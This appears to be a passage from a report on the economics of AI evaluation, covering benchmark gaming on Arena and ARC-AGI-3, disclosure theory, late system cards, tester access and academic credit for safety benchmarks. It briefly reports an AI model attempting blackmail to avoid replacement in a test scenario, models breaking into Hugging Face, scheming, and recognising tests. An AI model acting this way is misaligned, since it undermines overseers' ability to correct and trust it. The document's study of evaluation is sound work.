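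When Epoch tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's own result doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI may have given the model more computing power, the public model was a different version, and the two tests used different sets of problems. More recently, the best Anthropic models scored 87.8% on the benchmark's hardest tier, against Astra's 97.6%, so a developer can evidently do very well without commissioning the benchmark. The more lasting problem with the arrangement was that people who read about FrontierMath between its release in November 2024 and the o3 announcement that December couldn't have known that a developer had paid for it.

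### Choosing the best of many private versions

Arena shows what can happen to a measurement when a high rank is valuable. It turns visitors' votes in contests between two anonymous answers into a score for each model. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time.

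*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined about two million Arena contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and the two scores differed by 17 points.

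Chance alone can't explain a gain of 100 points. If ten equally good versions each receive 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, the random error in each score is roughly six points, and the highest of the ten scores will be about ten points too high on average. Most of the simulated gain presumably comes from versions that voters really would rate differently. A developer that releases the best of them has a model that voters like, and its score will be only slightly inflated. It still has a considerable advantage over a rival that entered one version and had to accept the result.

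*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some developers also have an advantage in access to data. OpenAI and Google each received roughly a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared about 30%. When the researchers added such data to a small model's training, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is the training return described above, except that the model may have learned mainly what Arena's voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

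Arena disputed much of this, replying that its policy on private testing was public, that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked and that it published scores only for models that developers had released. It also objected that the simulation was unrealistic, because picking the best version is partly a matter of finding a better model. That objection has some merit, for the reason given above, but it doesn't address the complaint about unequal access, since a small laboratory may not be able to afford 27 versions even if the rules allow them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

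The Llama 4 case was more clearly misleading. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. Meta had earned that score with an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, but it released a different version to the public. The announcement mentioned the experimental version, but many readers missed it. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. When Arena tested the public version, it came 32nd.

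The episode could also help researchers measure how much a model's rank affects its downloads. The downloadable model was the same before and after the correction, so a fall in downloads would suggest that people had been choosing it for its rank. Researchers would need to separate this effect from any fall caused by bad publicity.

### One model with two scores

Developers can change a headline score without changing the model. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by trying things. To take the test, a model needs a harness, software that passes it information about the puzzle, carries out its moves and manages what it remembers.

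On launch day, the foundation reported two results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike, and 99.9% on another harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI put the 99.9% in the first few sentences of its launch post, and The Next Web (2026) listed it among the launch's striking numbers. OpenAI said in a footnote that its set-up changed two settings to better match real-world use and that the changes didn't specifically target the test.

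A customer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software may care more about the 99.9%, but somebody comparing models needs the 62.7%, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI's table sets the 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, so Astra appears to score more than three times as high. On the Standard harness, it scores about twice as high, which is still a very large lead and would also have given OpenAI an impressive headline.

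IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a smaller mismatch in the launch of GPT-6.2. OpenAI reported that the new Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which another model stood in for Fable. If Fable averaged 60% on the 113 tasks (an assumed figure), full marks on the other nine would have raised its overall score by about three points, so the exclusion could account for part of the lead but not all of it.

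Safeguards can weaken a developer's capability results. Anthropic gives Fable strong safeguards, and when they block a request, another Claude model can answer instead. That may be why the leaderboard dropped the nine tasks missing from Fable's results. In the earlier Astra post, OpenAI explains that it left two Fable models out of three science benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions. Buyers reading those tables would see a dash where a model that refuses less often might have a score. The launch tables also have few places to show what the safeguards prevent.

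### When the leading models score much the same

If the leading models all get nearly full marks, capability scores should lose their value as advertising, and developers might compete on safety instead. This argument has some merit. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions, the six models in OpenAI's Astra table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Google's cheaper Flash model is second, 0.7 points behind Astra, which is about one question on the usual 198-question version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were nearly tied on Epoch AI's capability index, according to thezvi. Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow.

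Buyers also seem to be looking beyond the rankings. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* argues that companies are paying more attention to reliability, security and measurable business value. In its survey of 820 decision-makers, the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). A top-ranked model may not even be the usual choice. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi points out that Anthropic recommends its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most tasks, and that Fable 5.2 is the most expensive model in Artificial Analysis's cost comparison.

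So far, though, developers have mostly responded to close scores in other ways, such as replacing an old benchmark with a harder one. The models score almost the same on GPQA, but on Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test in the same table, Astra scores 64.6% and Claude Opus 5 scores 30.0%. Developers can also make small differences look bigger. In *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*, trilogyai redrew one of Anthropic's launch charts with a vertical axis starting at zero, and the gaps between models shrank noticeably.

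Developers compete mainly on price. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 gave better results at lower cost, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. The head of one technology company calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" (Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Price competition leaves less money for safety tests unless customers will pay for them.

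A lead in capability also still seems to bring in money. Yeni Şafak reports that freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic at Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Many users apparently send routine work to cheap models and pay much more for a better one when the task is hard. A believable claim to have the best model for hard tasks is worth a lot, even if most everyday users can't tell the models apart.

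Some competition on safety has begun. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But it also warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. OpenAI's only alignment comparison with a rival measures how often models cause harm while operating a computer. Astra caused harm in 2.4% of cases and the three Claude models in 9.5% to 18.3%, but OpenAI designed and ran the test.

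Customers who let an AI model update their records have an obvious reason to care about that result. But none of the 40 rows measures whether Astra could help somebody make a biological weapon, or how well its safeguards would stop them. We would expect roughly this pattern if safety scores earn developers money mainly when they measure risks to the customer.

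## Why a firm may not run or publish a safety test

A developer can keep the result of a safety test to itself, or avoid running the test if it expects bad news. It usually loses fairly little by staying silent. Economic theory suggests that customers will assume a silent seller has something to hide, but buyers of AI models mostly can't reason this way because they rarely know which tests a developer has run. Many of the dangers would also fall on people other than the buyers. Developers do still publish some embarrassing results, and a frightening result can even help to advertise a model.

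### Why silence should fail

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the theory with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box might hold anything up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as it likes but can't lie. If it labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the box has no label, they should assume it's empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, even if it has no competitors.

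*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of evidence about a product. Buyers assume that whatever he conceals is bad, so he conceals nothing that matters to their decision.

Suppose four AI models differ only in safety. A business that knew how safe each one was would pay $80 a month for model A, $60 for B, $40 for C and $20 for D (the figures are invented). Each developer has tested its own model. Buyers know the four values but not which model has which.

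If no developer publishes its result, buyers offer the average, $50, for any of the models. The developers of A and B can get more by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that the other two models are worth $40 and $20, so they offer $30 for either. The developer of C now gains by publishing too. Only D's result is then unpublished, and buyers pay $20 for the model, the same as if its developer had published. Buyers end up fully informed without a disclosure law.

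### Where the argument breaks down

The example assumes that every developer has run the test and that buyers know this. Milgrom states that buyers must be able to detect concealment, as if they could check a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows.

Suppose instead that there are many models, a quarter of them of each kind, and that only half the developers have run the test. Buyers can't tell a developer that is hiding a bad result from one that has no result. The untested models are worth $50 on average. If developers whose tests show that their models are worth $20 or $40 also stay silent, the average silent model is worth about $43, and that is what buyers will pay. By publishing, the developer of a $40 model would lose about $3 and the developer of a $20 model about $23, so only developers whose tests put their models in the better half publish.

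AI buyers are in roughly this position, because a blank beside a benchmark's name may mean that the developer never ran the test, ran a different one, or got a poor result. In the AI Index tables described earlier, 58 of the 63 entries for responsible AI were blank, and a reader could hardly assume that every blank meant a poor result.

Buyers also have to be able to check and compare what sellers tell them. Grossman confines his main result to statements that an outsider could easily verify after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is easy to make and nearly impossible to check. A developer's claim that a model is its safest yet is closer to the doctor's claim than to a statement of a diamond's weight. Even a numerical score helps little if rivals calculate theirs differently or outsiders can't repeat the test.

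Buyers may also learn little when a developer has more results than they can take in. In a second version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only a few of the seller's pieces of evidence, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. Buyers know this and assume that the rest are no better than the worst result they saw. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and reports the best five. The fifth-best score will be about 97.5 on average, so buyers learn only that the other 195 scores are somewhere between 0 and about 97.5.

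The argument fails altogether when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. The pressure to publish in the four-model example came from buyers who would pay more for a safer model. If the models differed only in how readily they would help a stranger make a weapon, a business might pay $50 for each of them even if it knew how they differed. No developer would then gain by publishing its results or lose by withholding them.

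Grossman suggests that when quality is too hard to verify, a seller can replace disclosure with a warranty against an event buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers should suspect a product that comes with less than a full warranty. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers whose records its model deletes, which would give it a reason to test for that fault even if it never published the result. But a warranty to customers wouldn't cover a stranger attacked with the model's help, and a catastrophe could leave the developer unable to pay.

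### When it pays not to know

Liability law affects whether a developer chooses to find out how risky its product is. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about their risks. Under negligence, the incentive depends on what courts mean by reasonable care.

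Suppose, again using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of damage. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing it costs $5 million, but nobody can fix it without running the test. A developer that tests would spend an average of $1.5 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of a $5 million repair.

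| When the developer must pay for the damage | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| Only if it knew about the flaw | Nothing | $1.5 million |
| If a reasonable developer would have tested | $10 million | $1.5 million |

If the law punishes only developers that knowingly release a dangerous product, a developer can avoid liability by not testing. A written test result could also become evidence against the company in court. Courts can remove the incentive not to test by treating a failure to test as carelessness, but they then have to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run, which is difficult when the field has so few standard safety tests. Strict liability, which applies whether or not the developer was careless, avoids that question but works poorly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the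 developer.

Disclosure duties can also discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) first considers firms that don't have to pay for the harm their products cause. If these firms already have information about risks, forcing them to disclose it is better for consumers. But firms collect more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves, so society can be better off without a duty to disclose.

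In the market where half the developers have tested, a developer that hasn't tested can sell its model for $43 a month per customer. If it runs the test, it has an even chance of a result worth publishing, which would bring in $70 on average, and an even chance of a bad result, which it would hide and still get $43. The average is about $57, so the test is worth $13 a month per customer. If the law required developers to publish any result they had, buyers would know that a silent developer hadn't tested and would pay it the average value of $50. A developer that tested would also get $50 on average, so the test would earn it nothing unless it could use what it learned to improve the model.

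According to Polinsky and Shavell, the same conclusion holds under negligence. Under strict liability, voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect, because consumers who will be compensated for any harm don't need to know the risk.

This is a good argument against a law that requires developers to publish whatever they know. It is weaker against a law that requires them to run specified tests and publish the results, because they can't avoid that requirement by remaining ignorant. The argument is also about consumers who face the risk themselves, but the most important readers of dangerous-capability evaluations are governments and potential victims, who don't set the model's price.

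A developer that has to test can still choose a test it is likely to pass. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that companies design internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. They expect companies to put off testing for harms that develop slowly and are hard to trace to a product, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. Neither paper measures how often this happens. Williams and Scurrell add that some tests may be missing by oversight, because most internal testers are adults with technical jobs who may not think of the ways a child or a confused elderly person would use the product.

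### What developers report about social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides the main direct evidence on what developers publish and why. The researchers searched 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers, for evaluations in seven areas: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators.

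Each report received a score for each area. A report that left the area out got 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1. A concrete result with little explanation got 2, and a result with enough detail for readers to understand how the developer had obtained it got 3. Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. (The scores for reports published at launch average only about 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably includes reports that developers published later.)

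The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how much more careful outsiders are. Reuel and colleagues found most of the outside sources by searching for work on these seven subjects, and they accepted only leaderboards and peer-reviewed papers. A paper about bias in language models will naturally cover bias in detail, while developers' reports cover a whole model and scored zero for every subject they omitted. The figures do show that anyone who wants detailed evidence on these subjects will usually have to get it from someone other than the developer.

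The researchers also found that reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. Their scores are quarterly, and some quarters include only one or two models, so yearly averages are easier to interpret.

| Release year | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
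| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Environmental reporting fell sharply. Bias reporting fell less, and its scores rose sharply in the third quarter of 2025, though that quarter had only 11 models. Changes in which developers released models could explain part of either trend, but not all of it, because some developers also reported less than they used to. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned such evaluations only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

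The environmental figures are the best evidence here that firms can choose not to publish results. Developers had published energy and emissions data before, so they knew how to do it. One employee of a for-profit developer told the researchers that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias wasn't currently a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate.

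In September 2025, researchers conducted ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers. One interviewee explained that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This closely matches what the theory of private returns predicts. Interviewees gave a similar reason for the relatively steady reporting on sensitive content. Business customers worry that a chatbot will embarrass them by saying something offensive, so companies already treat toxicity as a risk to manage. Interviewees saw bias and unequal performance as less connected to a company's reputation.

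Some interviewees also gave innocent reasons for not reporting, saying that they lacked staff or that no good test existed, particularly for privacy and the treatment of data workers. Only about 8% of developers' launch reports mentioned data workers, and outsiders can do little to fill that gap because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

Ten interviews can't show how common any of these motives is, and the researchers acknowledge that small companies and most of the world's regions are poorly represented. They scored whether developers reported an evaluation and in how much detail, but not the quality of the evaluation. They also disclose that some members of the research coalition had worked on models or evaluations in the study.

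The study's choice of topics is a more serious limit for our purposes. Reuel and colleagues left out joint work with AISI, METR and Apollo Research because it deals with matters such as biosecurity. Several of the seven areas they did cover, such as the financial cost of training a model, aren't safety topics in the usual sense. We therefore can't tell from the study whether developers hide or neglect dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers might well treat these evaluations differently, since their own safety policies depend on them and a launch decision can depend on the results.

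### Late and missing system cards

Developers normally publish test results for the more serious dangers in system cards, but in 2025 several models got their cards late or not at all. OpenAI launched its deep research tool on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August.

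Google said the March release was experimental and that it publishes cards when a model becomes generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need its own card because it wasn't a frontier model. An adviser to xAI said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but the public couldn't see the results for six weeks.

Each explanation may be true. A model that is less capable than one already on the market probably needs less testing. But terms such as "experimental" and "frontier" give the developer much freedom to decide when it owes the public a report, and people were already using all four products. A card published three weeks after launch can't inform early users' decision to adopt the model, though it may still help researchers and later customers.

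The delays also show why buyers can't easily punish a firm for staying silent. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of them was hiding a disaster when its model card was late or missing. A customer who assumed the worst about Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks would have given up a very good model, when the delay may have been only slow paperwork.

### What outside testers are able to do

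If developers publish too little, outsiders can test the models themselves, but much of this work requires the developer's cooperation. Terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's protections, which researchers must try to do when they test jailbreaks. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose their account or face legal action. Even a rarely enforced rule can discourage researchers, because they can't know in advance how the company will react to an embarrassing result.

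In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a safe harbour to protect researchers who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. The legal part is a promise not to sue, and the technical part protects researchers' accounts from suspension. To prevent ordinary misusers from claiming to be researchers, companies could let an independent body decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

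Safe harbours, which are promises not to punish testing, have gained support from people advising governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, recommends clear safe harbours for third-party evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want to protect only testers who follow established good practice, so that victims still have someone to hold liable. A safe harbour would cost little and would probably help most with safeguard evaluations of public products. It wouldn't get a tester access to a model before release, because it wouldn't oblige the firm to assist with testing.

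Testers have limited access to models before release. In 2026, some told Axios that developers were giving them far less time than before to study a new model, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

A shared limit on how many attempts can run at once can make a thorough test impossible. Suppose a hypothetical test has 200 tasks and needs ten half-hour attempts at each. With 20 attempts running at once, it takes 50 hours. If five testers split that limit equally, each can run only four attempts at once, and the test takes more than ten days. A tester who has five days must drop about half the tasks or make about half as many attempts at each, and fewer attempts make it easier to miss something the model does only occasionally.

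The kind of access testers get matters as much as the time they have. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer does. A few government testers had also received material such as the model's written reasoning or the company's internal documents. The written reasoning can help show whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test. Developers also frequently updated their products without letting testers check them again, so a sound result could be out of date within weeks.

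The public learns little about outside safety tests because most take place under confidential contracts, and some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them. If a card lists no outside test for biological risk and no tester has published one, readers can't tell whether the developer refused access, the tester ran out of time, or the contract kept the result private.

The testers' complaints don't prove that developers restrict access to avoid bad results. A company racing to launch has a commercial reason to shorten every stage, and it may want to protect an unreleased model as a valuable secret. Computing power is also limited, although a developer that serves millions of customers could presumably spare more for a few testers. Restricted access has much the same effect on the supply of tests whatever the motive.

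Longer testing before launch may not be enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers would then have to share models earlier, when the models are even more secret and may never become products.

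### Bad news that developers publish

Developers sometimes publish unfavorable safety results. The May 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, the model tried to blackmail the engineer 84% of the time. The card also included Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of the model, and Anthropic released a later version. OpenAI's unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, described in the last section, are more recent examples.

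Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers at AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then fixed them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, even though this gave each company a chance to embarrass a direct competitor.

These cases are hard to explain if companies publish only what flatters them. Staff may insist on honesty, and a company that has promised to report its tests would look bad if somebody leaked a hidden result. Admitting some faults also makes the rest of a system card easier to believe. And if few customers read system cards, a company that loses little business by leaving out a test also loses little by publishing a bad result, at least when it appears on page 80. We can't tell how much is still missing, because the examples come only from developers that chose to publish.

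Evidence that a model is dangerous can also be evidence that it is capable. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but initially withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. The announcement made headlines around the world, getting far more attention than a modest text generator normally would have, and critics accused the company of using fear to generate publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November.

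In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an undated essay that treats OpenAI's o1 as a current model, Anton Leicht argues that incentives favour dramatic evaluations of capability over more useful work. Testers feel pressure to look for frightening capabilities because such findings appeal to journalists and people on social media. Developers benefit too, because evidence that a model can scheme or hack suggests that it is clever. They can encourage alarming findings that flatter their models by choosing which testers get access and which results to feature in a system card.

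Leicht thinks propensity evaluations suffer most, because their results are hard to communicate. Reporters may distinguish between a model that could misbehave, one that can and one that will, but a 1% rate of bad behaviour makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate. A tester who spends months measuring the rate accurately therefore gets little extra attention.

He offers examples rather than data, and the other evidence is mixed. The Claude Opus 4 blackmail result attracted a lot of publicity, which fits his view that drama sells. But it was a propensity finding, which doesn't fit his view that the drama lies mainly in capability. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra fits his account better in one respect, since its tables included hacking tests. But they left out tests for biological weapons, which we would expect them to include if every kind of danger were good advertising.

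The claim that alarming results advertise a model seems more plausible when customers would pay for the same skill in another setting. Companies buy models that find flaws in their software so they can repair it, and a model that can plan a deception can presumably plan other things. Drug companies want help with biology, but few customers want to read that a product is good at the parts useful for weapons. A failed safeguard has no such appeal, because it suggests only that the developer can't control its product. If this reasoning is right, commercial incentives should lead developers to publish a fair number of tests for hacking and autonomy, fewer for biological weapons, and the fewest for safeguards that fail.

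Publicity could also reverse a firm's incentive to withhold dangerous results. If readers treat a dangerous score as a sign of a powerful model, a developer that reports no dangerous capabilities may seem to be behind its rivals. To avoid this, a developer might publish an alarming result that a cautious company would withhold, or design a test to produce one. The public would see more dangerous results, but not necessarily the ones a regulator needs.

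Leicht also worries that tests lose their influence when they have no consequences. Developers release models alongside worrying results, no disaster occurs, and people learn to ignore the next warning. Evaluators seldom say whether a developer should release the model, and the same finding supports opposite conclusions. If a model schemes after a tester prompts it to, worried readers focus on the scheming and sceptics on the prompt. Leicht says published results should lead to a clear recommendation, from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all. Apollo's advice about the early version of Claude Opus 4 was one such recommendation. Developers have the strongest reason to keep this kind of result out of their contracts with testers, because readers who know nothing about evaluation can understand it.

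## What researchers gain from building a benchmark

University researchers build most public benchmarks, and they work for academic credit rather than sales. The evidence suggests that safety benchmarks are cited about as often as other safety research, so a lack of citations does little to explain why there are so few new tests. It better explains why so many existing tests are neglected, because researchers get little credit for maintaining them. It is unclear whether researchers would get more credit for building capability benchmarks, since there doesn't seem to be a proper comparison of the two.

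### How academic credit works

A researcher who builds a benchmark usually writes a paper about it. A paper at a leading conference helps its authors get jobs, grants and promotions. Other researchers who run the benchmark cite the paper, and universities often treat a high citation count as a sign of influence.

A popular benchmark can collect citations for years. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) explains that benchmark datasets organise researchers around shared problems and give them a common measure of progress. Someone who invents a training method has to show that it beats older ones, and a familiar test convinces reviewers more easily. Anyone who builds a new test, whether for coding or safety, therefore has to persuade people to leave an established one.

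Researchers gain much less from maintaining a benchmark than from building one. In a hypothetical example, 100 research groups use a benchmark in a year, and a software library update breaks its code. The benchmark's creator could repair it in ten hours. If she doesn't, each group spends two hours on its own repair, or 200 hours in all. Her repair would be a small public good, but she would gain almost nothing from it. She gets roughly 100 citations either way, unless the fault drives users to another test, and the ten hours would delay her next paper.

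Researchers complained about the low status of this work well before the current worries about safety tests. In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues published *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, a study based on interviews with 53 AI practitioners. They found that people valued building models above collecting and checking the data those models depend on. The study was about applied AI in fields such as health, so it is only indirect evidence about academics who build tests. But Thomas, Ghadiyaram and Vanschoren, organisers of a major AI conference, cited it in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Datasets & Benchmarks Track* when they wrote that work on datasets and benchmarks was often undervalued and unsupported.

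### The NeurIPS track

NeurIPS, one of the three leading conferences in the earlier count of safety papers, had created a separate track for this work the year before. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung said the conference didn't offer enough incentives to work on data and benchmarks. In a typical recent year, fewer than five accepted papers focused on proposing new datasets, and only about ten on systematically comparing algorithms across many datasets. They partly blamed reviewing rules designed for papers about algorithms.

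The track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. Submissions reached 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The track accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, or about 460 papers, roughly 30 times as many as before the track existed.

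The benchmark track is still much smaller than the main track. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions that year, nearly 11 for every one to the benchmark track. But benchmark papers are no longer easier to publish or less prestigious. The main track accepted 25.8% of submissions in 2024, almost the same rate as the benchmark track, and papers from both tracks appear in the same proceedings.

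For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations and Datasets Track, on the grounds that evaluation is a scientific subject in its own right. A paper doesn't have to introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. The call for papers invites audits, reproductions, stress tests and refinements of existing tests, as well as negative results. Audits of datasets were already welcome in 2021, so this is partly a change of emphasis. Still, a researcher who finds that a well-known safety test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure now has an obvious place to publish.

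Several of the 2026 rules bear on whether a test will work for other people:

- Authors of a benchmark suite must supply documented code that runs when they submit the paper. Organisers can reject a submission without review if the code isn't accessible.
- Authors must make their data and code public by the deadline for final versions.
- New datasets should remain available for the long term, normally on an established hosting site.
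- Authors of datasets must describe them in a standard machine-readable format, including "responsible AI" fields for matters such as how they collected the data and what biases it has. Few authors filled in these fields in 2025, and Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, warn that the organisers will flag submissions that omit them.
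- Reviewers no longer see authors' names by default. In 2021 they did, because some datasets are hard to make anonymous.

These rules should produce more tests that run at release, but they do less to keep those tests running three years later. The 2021 announcement made authors responsible for maintaining their data, but the current call describes checks only at submission and before publication. Authors who stop maintaining a benchmark after that still keep the paper and its citations.

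A repair also has to be interesting enough to become a paper. Discovering that a tenth of a benchmark's answers are wrong might qualify, but updating its code to work with a new library almost certainly wouldn't. According to NeurIPS, 84% of the track's accepted papers in 2025 introduced new datasets, which leaves at most 16% for papers that only examined or improved existing ones. When NeurIPS surveyed 851 authors that year, a quarter thought review quality needed to improve, and their complaints included too much emphasis on new methods and too little on real-world impact. Of the 155 reviewers who answered a similar survey, 11% had judged submissions by the papers alone, without looking at the datasets directly.

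The growth figures cover every subject from medicine to computer vision, and NeurIPS doesn't report how much of the growth came from safety benchmarks. Safety may not have followed the overall trend. Between 2023 and 2024, submissions to the track rose by 84%, while the number of new safety benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue fell. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts submissions and the other counts published tests. But if academic credit for benchmarks was growing in those years, it didn't produce an obvious increase in safety tests.

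### How often researchers cite safety benchmarks

The most direct evidence on credit comes from *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, a March 2026 study that compares 31 safety benchmarks with 382 other safety papers on the same subjects, such as papers that propose a new attack or defence. The benchmarks came out between ChatGPT's launch at the end of November 2022 and the start of November 2024. Twelve test for jailbreaks, 13 for hallucination and six for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

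The 31 benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations each and the others averaged 47.8, as we would expect if benchmarks brought their authors less credit. But a few famous papers can raise an average a lot. One paper with 2,600 citations would add almost seven to the average of a group of 382.

The study therefore also used a statistical test based on ranks, which a few famous papers can't distort. Imagine pairing every benchmark paper with every other safety paper and noting which of the two has more citations. The size of the difference, called Cliff's delta, is

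δ = share of pairs in which the benchmark leads − share in which it trails

A value of zero means that neither group tends to lead. If we count a tie as half a lead, the benchmark leads in (1 + δ)/2 of the pairs. The results convert as follows:

| Measure | Average for benchmarks | Average for other safety papers | Pairs in which the benchmark leads | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
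| Citations | 30.6 | 47.8 | 57% | No |
| Citations per day | 0.095 | 0.114 | 56% | No |
| GitHub stars | About 55 fewer than the others | | 67% | Yes |

GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Among papers with public code, benchmarks tended to have more stars than other safety papers but had a lower average, presumably because, as with citations, the most popular attacks and defences attract enormous attention while many others attract hardly any. Some researchers surveyed for the study also said that other safety papers can get more attention than benchmarks but can also get very little. Building a benchmark might therefore suit a cautious researcher better than an ambitious one, who might prefer to gamble on a new attack.

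With only 31 benchmarks, the study could have missed a small difference in citations. Allowing for the margin of error, benchmarks lead in citations per day in about 45% to 65% of pairs. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a large citation penalty for building safety benchmarks, but a small one is possible.

Benchmarks probably look worse in this comparison than they would against average safety papers. The 382 comparison papers came from four curated lists of safety research on GitHub, so they were more prominent than typical safety papers. All 31 benchmarks were on the same lists, but the study also searched academic databases for benchmarks and found no others that met its criteria.

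### Famous authors and working code

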